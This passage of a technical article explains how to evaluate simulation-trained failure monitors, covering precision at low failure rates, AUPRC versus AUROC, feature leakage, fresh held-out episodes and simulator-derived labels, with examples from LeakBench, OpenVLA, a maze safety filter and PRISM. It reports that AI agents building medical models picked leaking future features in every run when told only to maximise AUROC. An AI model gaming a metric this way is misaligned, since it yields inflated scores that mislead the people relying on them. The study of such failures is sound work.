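precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of cases that fail, R is recall and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of safe cases that set off an alarm.

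Suppose one live job in 100 fails and the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 10,000 jobs, 100 fail and 9,900 are safe, so there are 495 false alarms. If the monitor catches 90 of the failures, its precision is 90/585, or about 15%. If leaked features inflated its recall to 90% and it catches only 60, its precision is 60/555, or about 11%. An operator would then see about eight false alarms for every correct alarm, instead of five or six.

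Simulated test sets usually contain many more failures than live systems, because developers plant faults to produce them. If 30% of the test episodes failed, the monitor with 90% recall would have a precision of 89%. Developers should recalculate precision with the failure rate they expect in use.

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the alarm threshold changes. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which audits AI agents that build medical prediction models, shows that AUPRC can reveal a leak that hardly changes AUROC. One of its tasks is to predict, 24 hours after admission, whether a patient will die in hospital. The data cover 430,731 admissions, 2.0% of which ended in death, and include variables that do not exist yet at 24 hours, such as length of stay and laboratory results from later days.

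Bao and colleagues refitted the same pipeline without the invalid variables. Including those variables had raised AUPRC by 0.38 but AUROC by only 0.07. They found the same pattern in simulated records and in records from 12 Chinese hospitals.

The difference arises because AUROC is the area under a curve of recall against the false-alarm rate. Both run from 0 to 1, so an improvement confined to false-alarm rates below 5% can add at most 0.05 to that area. But if the monitor in the example caught 90% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% instead of 5%, its precision would rise from 15% to about 65%.

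AUPRC helps developers notice such a leak, but optimising it doesn't prevent one. When Bao and colleagues had an automatic procedure select features to maximise AUPRC, it chose every leaking feature in all ten runs, as it did when maximising AUROC. Specifying when the prediction is made worked better. Agents based on GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash each chose leaking features in all ten runs when told only to maximise AUROC, and in none when told to predict at admission. With only ten runs, the 95% interval for zero out of ten extends to 31%.

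A high AUROC can also come with a poor alarm record. OpenVLA is a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera image in simulated tasks, which reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a linear probe on its activations to recognise the steps just before a failure. The probe's AUROC was 0.972, but its AUPRC was 0.352, and it raised an average of 3.32 alarms per episode when the image was undisturbed. Some of those alarms may have been correct, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 undisturbed episodes in another run.

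The 0.972 is probably too high for new episodes as well. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that their training and test runs share tasks, starting positions and a random seed. The same probe reached only 0.689 on failed episodes where the camera image was shifted instead of covered, even though the tasks and starting positions had appeared in training.

### A final test on newly generated episodes

Developers who have compared many versions of a monitor may have fitted it to their test episodes without noticing. A simple remedy, if they have a simulator, is to freeze the monitor, including its feature code and alarm threshold, then generate new episodes and score it on them once. The new episodes can't have influenced any earlier choice.

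Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, did nearly this. Their filter checks each action proposed for a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze and makes the ball brake if the action looks likely to end in a collision. A block stands in a random place in the maze and appears only in the camera image. Of the 3,000 episodes, they used 1,600 for training and 400 for choosing settings. They generated the other 1,000 only after fixing all models and settings, and used 600 to set the alarm threshold and 400 for the test.

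They set the threshold so that the filter would accept about 2% of hazardous actions. On the test episodes, the three versions of the filter accepted 1.8% to 2.1%, so the target held on new data. But a version that relied on the planner's compressed description of the image accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, because that description had lost the block's position. A version with a separate image encoder accepted 2.9%.

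New episodes, like any other simulated test set, do not reveal feature leakage, and they reveal example leakage only if they come from new scenarios. In the maze study, the block has only seven possible positions, so the test covers new movements of the ball but not new mazes. The maintenance monitor's developers should write new scenarios after the freeze. With the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, 200 new episodes from 50 scenarios are equivalent to about 80 independent episodes, but 200 from ten scenarios are equivalent to only about 19.

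Any unrealistic features of the old episodes also remain in the new ones. Mootz and colleagues tested the filter on random actions, but in use it would judge a planner's actions. When they ran it with a planner, 6% of 150 episodes ended in a wall contact for the version with the separate encoder, compared with 1% or less for the other two. That version also let the ball reach far more goals, and the others had fewer contacts partly because they often stopped the ball. Still, the equal rates on random actions did not carry over to the planner.

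A mistake in the labels can also carry over to a new test. The team trained their models with labels that overlooked collisions during the action itself, and corrected the definition for the evaluation. If they had kept the old definition, the labels for 1,000 new episodes would have overlooked those collisions too.

### PRISM and the source of its labels

PRISM, Sun and colleagues' emergency-stop monitor for humanoid robots, appears to avoid feature leakage but still depends on its simulator for labels. A humanoid falls if someone cuts its power, so its emergency stop is a controller that brings it to a stable standing position. The team worked with a Unitree G1 robot that picks up an object from a conveyor cart, carries it to another area and releases it.

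A simulated stop from each state determines its label. The state is "unsafe" if the robot falls or collides with something and "safe" if it reaches the standing position. The monitor's inputs are the robot's own sensor readings and its position as measured by cameras. Both are also available for a live robot, so the monitor can make its estimate without the simulated stop.

PRISM concentrates its simulated stops on the kinds of state where the monitor has made large errors. With about 7,300 labelled states, the monitor correctly classified 87.9% of unsafe states, compared with 78.3% when it used a similar number of evenly spaced states. But PRISM's states came from 54 runs of the task and the evenly spaced states came from 30, so the gain may partly reflect more varied runs.

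Sun and colleagues then changed the simulated physics without retraining the monitor:

| Simulated conditions | Unsafe states classified correctly | Safe states classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| Weaker or stronger joint damping | 88.2% | 92.0% |
| Lower friction | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| Higher friction | 74.7% | 91.5% |

On a floor with more grip, the robot's feet no longer slide a little during a sudden stop, so it can tip over their edges. Unsafe states also became more common, so the share of all tested states that the monitor wrongly passed as safe rose from 3.4% to 9.3%. These errors occurred without any leakage, because the monitor had learned which stops succeed at the friction levels used in training.

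The team also tested PRISM on five runs of the real robot kept out of training. It correctly classified 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones. On their project page, Sun and colleagues call the first figure "real-world unsafe accuracy". However, the only method they describe for labelling real runs is to record the robot's states, replay them in the simulator and run the emergency stop there, so the labels of the five test runs appear to be simulated too. The obstacles may also have been virtual, since the team used a headset to project a virtual environment around the robot and checked for collisions in simulation.

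The 94.1% is best read as agreement with the simulator on states that a real robot visited. This is useful because a monitor can fail on real sensor readings even if the simulator's physics is right. But if the real floor had more grip than the simulated one, the monitor and the test labels would have the same error, and the score would not fall.

The same problem affects a stronger claim in the paper. With a cautious threshold, PRISM caught 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation but correctly classified only 62% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that a rate above 99% meets the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial safety level. A test against simulated stops can't establish that for a physical robot, especially since a change in simulated friction alone lowered the monitor's score by 14 percentage points.

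Testing some stops on the physical robot, perhaps in a harness, would give labels that don't depend on the simulator. A few tests can reveal a large error, but they can't show that the error is small. If the robot stopped successfully from all 20 of 20 independently chosen states that the monitor classified as safe, the true failure rate among such states could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

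In the earlier example, the simulator leaves out network congestion, which causes a third of real failures, so a maintenance monitor that catches 60% of simulated failures may catch only 40% of real ones. With one failure per 100 jobs and a 5% false-alarm rate, its precision would be about 7%. The four AUROCs given at the start would stay the same.

### What to report

Mahato and Ren include a table that sets what they tested beside what a proper held-out test would require, such as different starting positions and several random seeds. This lets a reader see at once how far the score can be trusted. Developers of any simulation-trained monitor can do much the same by reporting seven items, shown here for the running example:

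- **Moment of judgement:** after the servers reply to the agent's tenth action and before its eleventh.
- **Feature sources:** the job request for the task instruction, and the log of steps 1–10 for the error count and longest wait.
- **Group definition:** the scenario.
- **Number of groups:** 100 scenarios, with 20 episodes each.
- **Tests run:** each leakage test and its result, including whether it found the leaks that the developers planted.
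- **All four scores:** 0.97, 0.91, 0.84 and 0.72, each with an interval from resampling whole scenarios.
- **Source of the test labels:** eight simulated rollouts per episode, with no outcomes from live jobs.
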